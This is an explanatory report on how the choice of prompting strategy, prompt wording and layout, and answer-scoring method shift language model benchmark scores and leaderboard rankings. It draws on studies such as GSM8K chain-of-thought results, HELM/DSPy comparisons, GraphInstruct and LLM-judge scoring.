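# How the choice of prompting strategy changes language model benchmark rankings, and what average scores hide

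## What is a prompting strategy, and how does it enter a benchmark score?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems with numerical answers, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. A leaderboard lists models by score, and people choosing a model often treat the order as a ranking of ability.

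A prompting strategy is a general way of posing a task to a language model. An evaluator can send the bare question, place a few solved questions before it, or add an instruction to reason step by step. This choice can change a benchmark score substantially. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one OpenAI model solved 10.4% of GSM8K's problems from the bare question and 40.7% once they added the words "Let's think step by step". The effect varies between models, so leaderboard rankings can depend on the strategy used. Most readers never see that choice because, as Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, public leaderboards typically test every model with one fixed prompt.

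### Four strategies in a two-by-two design

Take this item: a shop has 40 eggs, sells 14, and then receives 3 boxes of 6. How many eggs does it have now? The correct answer is 44. Each cell below contains the full text a model would receive under one strategy.

| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | *Zero-shot.* A shop has 40 eggs. It sells 14 and then receives 3 boxes of 6. How many eggs does it have now? | *Zero-shot chain-of-thought.* A shop has 40 eggs. It sells 14 and then receives 3 boxes of 6. How many eggs does it have now? Let's think step by step. |
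| **Solved examples** | *Few-shot.* A bus carries 12 people. Five get off and eight get on. How many are on the bus? The answer is 15. A shop has 40 eggs. It sells 14 and then receives 3 boxes of 6. How many eggs does it have now? | *Few-shot chain-of-thought.* A bus carries 12 people. Five get off and eight get on. How many are on the bus? After five get off, 12 − 5 = 7 remain. Eight get on, and 7 + 8 = 15. The answer is 15. A shop has 40 eggs. It sells 14 and then receives 3 boxes of 6. How many eggs does it have now? |

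The rows of the table show whether the prompt includes solved examples, and the columns show whether it elicits intermediate steps before the answer. An evaluator who tests all four prompts can tell how much of a gain comes from the examples and how much from the reasoning. The table has room for only one example per few-shot prompt, but a real one would usually contain several.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) defined zero-shot and few-shot in the sense used here and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, the common practice was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands of examples of the task. Brown and colleagues instead left the trained model unchanged and put examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with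 no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. They considered zero-shot testing "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may need an example to know what form the answer should take. They also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size, so changing the strategy raised some models' scores more than others'.

Ordinary examples helped much less with problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept the few-shot format but wrote out the working between each example question and its answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for all but one of their arithmetic benchmarks. They then tested which part of the added text improved the scores. In one control, the examples led the model to print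 a row of dots, as long as the equation needed for the problem, instead of the reasoning. In another, the reasoning came after the answer. Both controls scored about the same as ordinary few-shot prompting, which suggests that the steps help because the model generates them before the answer and bases the answer on them.

Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples. Their zero-shot chain-of-thought used the same sentence for every kind of task, whereas Wei and colleagues had needed examples suited to each. Few-shot chain-of-thought still scored higher when its examples matched the task, but its scores fell when the examples came from a different type of question.

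### Three things that go by the name of "prompt"

Evaluators who say they changed the prompt may have changed the strategy, the exact wording and layout, or how the harness reads and marks the answer. A harness is the code and settings that present items to a model and mark its output. The labels "zero-shot" and "few-shot chain-of-thought" describe only the strategy.

Prompts that use the same strategy can be worded very differently. Wei and colleagues had three people each write out the reasoning for the same example questions. The scores differed, but every version beat ordinary few-shot prompting by a wide margin, so in that experiment the strategy mattered more than the phrasing. But small changes within a strategy can also have a large effect. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the few-shot examples raised GPT-3's score from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4% on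 a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews.

Marking often changes along with the strategy, though it looks like the most mechanical of these choices. For the two zero-shot strategies, Kojima and colleagues added a closing phrase to get a final answer and then took the first number in the output, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. For the two few-shot strategies, their code looked for the words "The answer is" and, if it did not find them, searched backwards from the end of the text.

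Their results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, show how much this can matter. With a closing phrase fitted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% zero-shot and 54.8% with zero-shot chain-of-thought. With the plain phrase "The answer is", the same two strategies scored 54.3% and 52.3%. Step-by-step reasoning therefore appears to raise the score by 42.1 points or lower it by 2.0, depending on the closing phrase. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% score is probably a result of the code failing to find a yes or no in many outputs (a parse failure), and a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

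*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly separates generating outputs, which covers prompt format and model settings, from evaluating them, which covers scoring criteria and graders. Evaluation software increasingly separates the two as well. For example, EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness* lets users change the prompt format and the scorer independently.

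The prompting strategy may then be one more setting that a reader has to look up, as it is for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation library, *GPQA* has a switch for chain-of-thought. O.Carmo's *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* found that EleutherAI's harness lists the same benchmark as separate tasks, some zero-shot, some few-shot and some with chain-of-thought, so "the model's GPQA score" could refer to any of them.

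### From marked items to scores and rankings

Suppose that the wording, layout and marking rule stay fixed. For a model *m*, a strategy *s* and a benchmark of *N* items, let *x*ᵢ(*m*, *s*) equal 1 if the harness marks the answer to item *i* right and 0 if it marks it wrong. The score is the average:

*S*(*m*, *s*) = [*x*₁(*m*, *s*) + *x*₂(*m*, *s*) + … + *x*ₙ(*m*, *s*)] / *N*, where the last term is for item *N*.

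If a benchmark gives partial credit, or the evaluator collects several answers to each item, *x*ᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1. Either way, the score measures a model and a strategy together, and it is an estimate from a limited number of items. Aali and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 points on a reasoning benchmark with 1,000 items, and nearly ±5 points on the 446 items of GPQA.

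The **strategy effect** is a model's score under a given strategy minus its zero-shot score on the same items. The table below shows the effects for text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model that Kojima and colleagues tested, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Both few-shot rows use eight examples.

| Strategy | GSM8K score (%) | Strategy effect (points) | MultiArith score (%) | Strategy effect (points) |
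|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4 | – | 17.7 | – |
| Few-shot | 15.6 | +5.2 | 33.8 | +16.1 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 40.7 | +30.3 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 48.7 | +38.3 | 93.0 | +75.3 |

On GSM8K, adding examples raised the score by 5.2 points without reasoning and 8.0 points with it. Adding reasoning raised the score by 30.3 points without examples and 33.1 points with them, so most of the gain came from reasoning.

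Published figures for the gain from chain-of-thought use different baselines. Wei and colleagues compared their method with ordinary few-shot prompting and reported no zero-shot scores. On GSM8K, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 39.0 points higher with few-shot chain-of-thought than with ordinary few-shot prompting, and 44.4 points higher than the zero-shot score that Kojima and colleagues later measured. Only the 44.4-point gain is a strategy effect as defined here.

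**Prompt sensitivity** is how widely one model's score varies across prompts. Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInstruct*, a benchmark in which models construct networks of nodes and links to order, ran 11 models under these same four strategies and took the standard deviation of each model's four scores. The range, highest score minus lowest, is a simpler alternative. Two invented models, with their scores in the order of the table above, show how the measure behaves:

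- Model A scores 60, 62, 64 and 66: range 6, standard deviation 2.2.
- Model B scores 66, 64, 62 and 60: range 6, standard deviation 2.2.

Few-shot chain-of-thought adds 6 points to A's zero-shot score and takes 6 points from B's, yet their prompt sensitivity is identical because it reflects only the size of the change, not its direction. Prompt sensitivity also depends on which prompts the evaluator included, so a value computed over four strategies can't be compared with one computed over fifty rewordings of a single strategy.

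**Rank correlation** compares two orderings of the same models on a scale from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for full agreement. The usual version is Spearman's. With *n* models and no ties, and with *d* standing for the difference between a model's two ranks, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]. For four models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under zero-shot:

- ranks of 2, 1, 3, 4 under another strategy give Σ*d*² = 2 and a correlation of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8;
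- ranks of 4, 3, 2, 1 give Σ*d*² = 20 and a correlation of 1 − 120/60 = −1.

Swapping the bottom two models would also give 0.8, since the formula gives no special weight to first place. A single swap also matters less on a longer list. On a leaderboard of 20 models, swapping the top two leaves the correlation above 0.99. Two rankings can therefore agree almost perfectly by this measure and still give different answers to someone who wants only the best model.

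### When the model reasons without being asked

Many current models don't fit the two-by-two design, which assumes that a model answers immediately unless the prompt gets it to write out steps first. They are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before the answer without being instructed to. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls them a standard part of modern releases.

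Developers control the amount of this reasoning mainly through a setting separate from the question. OpenAI's current developer guide describes a reasoning-effort parameter with values from "none" to "max", but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none". According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude models have five effort levels, and developers cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5. Models like these cannot be tested in the left-hand column of the design, because they can reason even when a zero-shot prompt does not ask them to.

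The effort setting now does part of what a chain-of-thought prompt did. In *Steering thinking*, Anthropic tells developers to set the effort level first and adjust the wording only if that isn't enough. In Anthropic's tests, the sentence "Answer directly without deliberating." did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. The setting and the prompt are not fully separate, though, because Anthropic's system writes the chosen effort level into the prompt that the model receives. Worked examples prompt a model to reason in steps and also show it which steps to take, which the effort setting cannot do.

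In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI advised against telling its earlier o-series reasoning models to "think step by step", which it said was unnecessary and sometimes a hindrance. The results for o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the comparison by Aali and colleagues, fit that advice. Its average score over seven benchmarks went from 73.2% zero-shot to 72.7% with zero-shot chain-of-thought, a difference well within the margin of error, while the five other models gained between 4.3 and 9.7 points. One model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but the result is what one would expect if such models already reason step by step without being told to.

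If an evaluator doesn't set the effort level, Claude Opus 5 runs at high and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so the evaluator compares them at different settings. Even setting the same level doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5. Results can also be harder to repeat when the evaluator can't set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output. Aali and colleagues ran each test once with the temperature at zero. But in *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, so an evaluator of those models needs repeated runs to tell a small strategy effect from chance variation.

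## How far do scores and rankings move when the strategy changes?

In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, under two prompting methods. Gemini Ultra scored higher under one method and GPT-4 under the other.

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Lead |
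|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, five examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Chain-of-thought, 32 samples | 90.04 | 87.29 | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 points |

In the second method, the model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them reach the same answer, the harness takes that answer. Otherwise it uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. The method combines a prompting strategy with a voting rule. Google ran GPT-4 this way through OpenAI's API and took GPT-4's five-shot score from published results. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the sampling error on each score is roughly ±0.6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain either lead.

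The order reversed because the change of method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's. In general, when the strategy changes, a trailing model overtakes the leader only if the change in its score exceeds the change in the leader's by more than the original gap. Gemini Ultra had trailed by 2.7 points and gained about 5.4 more than GPT-4. A strategy that adds ten points to every model therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that adds three points to a single model can change it if the scores are close.

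Google mixed the two methods in its headline comparison. On its Gemini web page, it set Gemini Ultra's 90.0% from the 32-sample method beside GPT-4's five-shot 86.4%, and noted that the prompting techniques differed. Gemini Ultra leads by 3.6 points in that comparison, but by 2.75 when both models use the 32-sample method. The GSM8K results in *Gemini* also mix methods. Gemini Ultra's 94.4% is a majority vote over 32 answers, GPT-4's 92.0% comes from five-shot chain-of-thought after fine-tuning, and the 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude 2 is zero-shot. Readers can't tell how much of the difference between these scores comes from the models themselves.

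### Six models and five prompts

Aali and colleagues, a group at Stanford, made a broader comparison by joining two existing tools. HELM is an evaluation framework with public leaderboards, and DSPy is a programming framework that assembles and optimises prompts automatically. They put six models through seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five prompting methods:

- HELM's usual zero-shot prompt;
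- the same instruction in DSPy's layout, also zero-shot;
- zero-shot chain-of-thought in DSPy's layout;
- BFRS, which collects questions that the model has already answered correctly, tries random sets of up to three as worked examples, and keeps the set that scores best on validation questions;
- MIPROv2, which searches for a good instruction and good examples together.

The last two also ask for reasoning, so they are forms of few-shot chain-of-thought. The table gives each model's average over the seven benchmarks, first with HELM's prompt and then with whichever of the five methods gave the highest average.

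| Model | HELM prompt (%) | Best method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | +2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.9 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.2 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 60.4 | +12.6 |

The models rank in the same order under all five methods, even though their gains are very unequal. Qwen3 4B gained 5.6 points more than Llama 3.3 70B but had started 9.4 points behind. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were only 0.4 points apart, but they gained almost the same amount. The gap between first and last place fell from 23.1 points to 12.8.

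Some of these gains come from the prompt's layout rather than the strategy. o3 Mini's best average came from the second method, which differs from HELM's prompt only in layout. Layout had an even larger effect on GPQA, where Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8% when the same zero-shot instruction appeared in DSPy's layout. Adding chain-of-thought didn't change that score.

Rankings were less stable on individual benchmarks than on the average. Aali and colleagues found that ranking models by their best scores instead of their scores under HELM's prompt changed the order on five of the seven benchmarks. On two of them, the leader changed from o3 Mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where o3 Mini led 77.1% to 76.3% under HELM's prompt but trailed 78.4% to 80.6% on best scores. The two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so these scores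 alone don't establish which model is better in either, though a test that compared their answers question by question would be more sensitive. The best scores also came from different strategies, zero-shot for o3 Mini and MIPROv2 for Claude.

The other new leader appeared on MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate medical values from patient notes. o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% when each model's best score was used. Claude's 0.6-point lead means little, but the loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead is more significant, and the ranks alone don't show its size.

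On GSM8K the change went the other way, from a near-tie to a clear difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1%, with overlapping intervals. With better prompts, GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2%, and the intervals no longer overlapped. Qwen3 4B rose from last place (80.2%) to second (91.9%). The rank correlation between the two GSM8K orders is only 0.37, although the order of the same six models on the seven-benchmark average doesn't change.

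Choosing each model's highest score after seeing the results slightly inflates the best scores, because it favours scores that are high by chance. This can't explain the whole improvement, since each of the three reasoning methods beat HELM's prompt by a statistically significant margin when Aali and colleagues pooled all the models and benchmarks. The choice among advanced methods can still change a ranking. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o by 75.3% to 68.7% with MIPROv2, but GPT-4o led by 73.2% to 69.5% with GEPA, another automatic prompt optimiser.

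### Four leaderboards from one benchmark

Aali and colleagues did not test few-shot prompts without reasoning on every model. GraphInstruct, in which models build graphs (nodes connected by links, or edges), covers all four combinations: with and without examples, and with and without reasoning. Wei and colleagues wrote 800 instructions for it and sorted them into six levels.

| Level | Instructions | What the model has to do | Share of total score |
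|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 100 | Write a readable graph with a given number of nodes and edges | 5% |
| L1 | 200 | Meet one explicit constraint, such as "a tree with 10 nodes" | 10% |
| L2 | 200 | Meet at least four constraints at once | 15% |
| L3 | 150 | Match numerical properties, such as how densely the nodes connect | 20% |
| L4 | 100 | Imitate a type of real network, such as a social or molecular one | 25% |
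| L5 | 50 | Carry out a series of edits on a given graph | 25% |

The levels are different kinds of task and aren't ordered by difficulty. Code scores the outputs by checking that each graph is valid and meets the constraints, and at the higher levels it also compares them with reference graphs. Half of the total score, which runs from 0 to 1, comes from the 150 instructions in L4 and L5, so the leaderboard depends partly on the weights Wei and colleagues chose.

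Eleven models answered every instruction five times under each strategy, for about 176,000 outputs in total. The few-shot prompts contained three examples from the same level as the task. Wei and colleagues left out specialised reasoning models such as o3 Mini. The table gives total scores, with ranks among the eleven models in brackets.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
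|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 0.859 (1) | 0.884 (1) | 0.878 (1) | 0.902 (1) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.831 (2) | 0.853 (2) | 0.861 (3) | 0.871 (3) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.829 (3) | 0.848 (4) | 0.862 (2) | 0.879 (2) |
| GPT-4o | 0.827 (4) | 0.844 (5) | 0.808 (7) | 0.823 (7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.822 (5) | 0.840 (6) | 0.829 (5) | 0.840 (5) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.816 (6) | 0.831 (7) | 0.823 (6) | 0.834 (6) |
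| GPT-4.1 | 0.813 (7) | 0.850 (3) | 0.802 (8) | 0.811 (8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.809 (8) | 0.831 (8) | 0.846 (4) | 0.861 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.754 (9) | 0.738 (10) | 0.786 (9) | 0.713 (10) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.752 (10) | 0.742 (9) | 0.784 (10) | 0.715 (9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.721 (11) | 0.682 (11) | 0.731 (11) | 0.682 (11) |

Anthropic's Sonnet-4.6 comes first and Llama-3.1-8B last on all four leaderboards, and the same three models always fill the bottom three places. Nearly all the larger moves happen between first place and the bottom three. Under zero-shot, only 0.022 separates second place from eighth, so a model can move several places if a strategy helps it slightly more or less than it helps the others. GPT-4.1 is seventh under zero-shot, third under few-shot and eighth under both chain-of-thought prompts. Qwen3.5-35B is eighth under zero-shot and few-shot, and fourth under both chain-of-thought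 prompts.

With few-shot examples, GPT-4.1 scores 0.019 higher than Qwen3.5-35B. When the examples include reasoning, Qwen3.5-35B leads by 0.050. Both leads are well above 0.005, the threshold beyond which Wei and colleagues treat a difference as robust. They took this rule of thumb from a separate experiment with one model, so it is weaker support than a confidence interval for each difference would be. GPT-4.1's third place on the few-shot leaderboard is less secure, because the models in second and fourth place are only 0.003 and 0.002 away.

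The rank correlations, calculated from these four orders, show which choices of strategy matter most here:

| | Few-shot | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Few-shot | – | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | – | – | 0.99 |

The two chain-of-thought leaderboards are almost identical, even though only one of the prompts contains examples. Rankings differ most between few-shot prompting and the two chain-of-thought strategies. An evaluator who ran only the chain-of-thought prompts could reasonably conclude that strategy hardly affects the ranking. The total scores also combine opposite effects, since few-shot prompting lowered the average score on L2 and raised it on L4.

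A higher rank can come with higher token use. Qwen3.5-35B ranked eighth under zero-shot, using about 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) for each valid graph, and fourth under few-shot chain-of-thought, using about 5,600.

### A more stable ranking

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found much less movement. It tested seven models from the Gemma 4, Phi-4 and Qwen3 families under zero-shot, zero-shot chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. The benchmarks were GSM8K, the three easiest levels of a competition mathematics set called MATH, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each model answered the same 238 items per benchmark under every strategy. Its overall score was a weighted average in which the two mathematics benchmarks counted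 for 70%.

The overall ranking of the seven models under zero-shot prompting had a correlation of 0.964 with the ranking under zero-shot chain-of-thought, and 0.929 with the ranking under few-shot chain-of-thought. The first figure means that one pair of neighbouring models swapped places (1 − 12/336 = 0.964), and the second means that two separate neighbouring pairs did.

One of those pairs was at the top of the ranking. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored higher than the smaller Gemma-4-E4B with zero-shot prompting (77.6% to 75.1%), but lower with zero-shot chain-of-thought (72.4% to 74.2%) and few-shot chain-of-thought (69.9% to 75.8%). The zero-shot lead was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09, or 0.44 after correcting for the number of comparisons), so it is again uncertain which model is better under that strategy.

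Lower in the ranking, the models were too far apart for most strategy effects to change their order. Under few-shot chain-of-thought, the two Qwen3 models scored about 64% and 62%, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning 30% and Phi-4-Reasoning 7%. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning would need to gain more than 30 points relative to the model above it to move up a place. Parse failures also helped keep Phi-4-Reasoning last, since on GSM8K the harness found no answer in at least 95% of its outputs under every strategy. A high rank correlation among models this far apart is weak evidence about how stable the rankings would be among models with similar scores.

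The strategies were also more alike in practice than their names imply. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, which made up 30% of the overall score, even the chain-of-thought prompts included an instruction to give only the answer. When Manik and Wang later let four of the models write a short rationale and then a clearly marked answer on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy with chain-of-thought but no examples rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. The gain came partly from the reasoning and partly from answers that the harness could parse more easily. Their main rankings may therefore understate how much real step-by-step prompting would change the order.

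Rankings moved more on single benchmarks here too. On a 500-item version of TruthfulQA, Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of the Gemma models, scored 50.0% zero-shot, about ten points below each of the other two. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, it scored 51.0% and moved into first place because the other two fell to about 42%. Both prompts asked for only the answer, so the most likely cause is the difference in wording, not reasoning by the models.

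### When only the wording or layout changes

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much small changes of this sort affect a ranking when the strategy stays the same. They altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos, splitting words, surrounding the prompt with quotation marks or newlines, or paraphrasing the question. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer.

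Romanou and colleagues then ranked six open-weight Llama and Qwen models on each benchmark before and after a single change. The order differed in 63% of cases. That figure counts any difference, including a swap between two nearly equal models. They also ran each condition only once, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

Rank correlations better show how far the rankings moved. In zero-shot tests, adding quotation marks or newlines around the prompt gave average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. With six models, the correlation is 0.66 when one model moves three places and the three it passes each move one. Splitting words or putting spaces around punctuation had less effect, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. Rankings changed less in few-shot tests, where the correlations were 0.73 for quotation marks and newlines and 0.95 to 0.96 for the other two changes.

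Changes to words, such as typos and splits, left more of the ranking intact than padding around the prompt did, partly because they lowered the models' scores more evenly. For each model, Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful change of each type and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Changes to words lowered the scores of all six open-weight models by between 7.1 and 9.4 points, while padding lowered Qwen-32b's score by 5.4 points and Llama3.1-8b's by 21.6.

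These correlations are no higher than those between different strategies in GraphInstruct, although the models and tasks differ. A new strategy nearly always brings new wording and often a new layout, so testing one prompt per strategy can't show whether the strategy, the wording or the layout changed a model's rank. Two commercial models from 2025 were uneven in the same way. By the same measure, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points when the questions were paraphrased and 0.8 when they were padded, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 and 1.9. If the two models had started with equal scores, Claude Opus 4.5 would have ranked higher after paraphrasing and GPT-5 after padding.

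## How much of the movement comes from how answers are scored?

A new prompt can change the form of a model's answers without changing their content. If option C is carbon dioxide, a model may answer "C" to one prompt and "carbon dioxide" to another, and scoring code that expects a letter will give credit only for the first. On some benchmarks, scoring errors like this account for most of the variation in scores across prompts. They account for less of it on hard questions, where the answers themselves change. The evidence that scoring errors cause this variation is stronger for rewordings of a prompt than for changes of strategy.

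### Three ways of marking an answer

Take the question "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?", with the options A. oxygen, B. nitrogen, C. carbon dioxide and D. helium.

A harness can let the model write a reply, search it for a pattern such as a standalone letter from A to D, and compare the match with the answer key. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) used this pattern after converting each reply to capitals. If the correct answer is option C, carbon dioxide, then "C" and "The answer is C" both pass, but "Carbon dioxide" is marked wrong because it contains no standalone letter. "It is a gas called carbon dioxide" could count as option A, because the article "a" becomes "A" in capitals.

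Comparing likelihoods avoids the problem of reading a reply, since the model doesn't write one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the harness can attach each option to the question and calculate that option's probability. The most probable option counts as the model's answer.

The result depends on how the code treats options of different lengths. Suppose that "oxygen" is one token with a probability of 0.30, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, so oxygen wins. Parupudi instead averaged the logarithms of the probabilities over an option's *T* tokens:

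score(option) = [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T] / *T*

This compares 0.30 with √(0.20 × 0.90) = 0.42, so carbon dioxide scores higher. Wording also affects the result, because a model may assign a higher probability to a common phrase than to a rare one, regardless of which is correct.

The harness can also have another language model judge the reply. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) told their judge to ignore any explanation, not to answer the question itself, and to return a verdict of true or false with a reason. A judge can accept "carbon dioxide", "CO₂" or "option C", but it also makes mistakes.

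Open-ended questions give marking code more chances to reject a right answer. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, Hua and colleagues' rule-based marking measured how many words a reply shared with the reference. "Fifty years" shares one word of two with "50 years", so it earned half marks. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) describes a model that works out a dividend correctly and writes "19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million), but scores zero because the reference says "Rs. 19,000 crore".

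Strict text matching can also count equivalent human answers as disagreements. When Pall used it to compare two human annotators' answers to 44 numerical questions about Indian financial rules, 36 matched. A manual review found that the other eight pairs of answers were equivalent.

### The case that sensitivity is mostly an artifact

Hua and colleagues argue that poor scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. Conventional scoring compared likelihoods on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, counted shared words on NarrativeQA, and extracted the final answer on MATH. Hua and colleagues then tested the models again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

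For each pair of templates, they calculated the rank correlation between the two model rankings. The table gives the average correlations, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional marking | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
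| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions. It had no rule-based marking to compare, and its correlation with a judge was 0.81.

Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, had one of the largest drops in variation. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25, the rate for random guessing, to 0.90, and the standard deviation across templates was 0.28. With a judge, its accuracy averaged 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper's text also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but this is probably a misprint, because twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.) Older models' scores also varied less with a judge. Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018, which suggests that the stability isn't limited to recent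 models.

The wording of the templates may explain why likelihood scoring did so badly. One template includes the instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", which makes an option's letter or text alone an unnatural continuation. The harness therefore probably compared the likelihoods of replies that the model had been instructed not to give.

Rankings can be stable without a judge. On MATH, the conventional scoring code simplified algebraic expressions and checked them for equivalence before comparing them with the answer key, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

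Several results limit this argument. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50 when a judge scored the answers. Among four models, one model moving two places gives a correlation of 0.4, so the typical change of template still reordered them considerably. The correlation for all seven models is 0.90, most likely because the three commercial models are well ahead of the four small open ones and rarely change places with them.

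Human marking confirms that some answers really do change. Three people marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The mark was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the rest, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the average, so a model's score can stay steady while its individual answers change.

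The improvement on the multiple-choice benchmarks also has two possible causes. Likelihood scoring doesn't use a written reply but a judge needs one, so Hua and colleagues changed both what the model did and how they marked it. Their templates varied the wording within a strategy, with no comparison of zero-shot prompts with few-shot or chain-of-thought prompts, so their results can't show how much of a strategy effect comes from marking.

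### Judges can reorder the models too

In Hua and colleagues' tests, the judge usually agreed with people. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.92 over all six benchmarks but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave nearly the same average scores. Prompt sensitivity, measured as the standard deviation of scores, also changed little except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it was 0.020 when the model judged its own replies and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

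Pall found a much larger disagreement between a judge and strict text matching. Twelve models answered 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, and Pall scored the same answers both ways. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards was −0.27. Pall chose a judge unrelated to any of the twelve models because earlier research had found that judges tend to prefer answers from their own model family.

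DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching, with 75.1%, but the judge accepted 93.9% of the replies that strict matching had rejected. When Pall gave credit for a reply that passed either test, the model tied for first place. Reply length doesn't seem to explain the judge's acceptances, because it didn't predict which rejected replies the judge would accept once Pall accounted for the task and the model.

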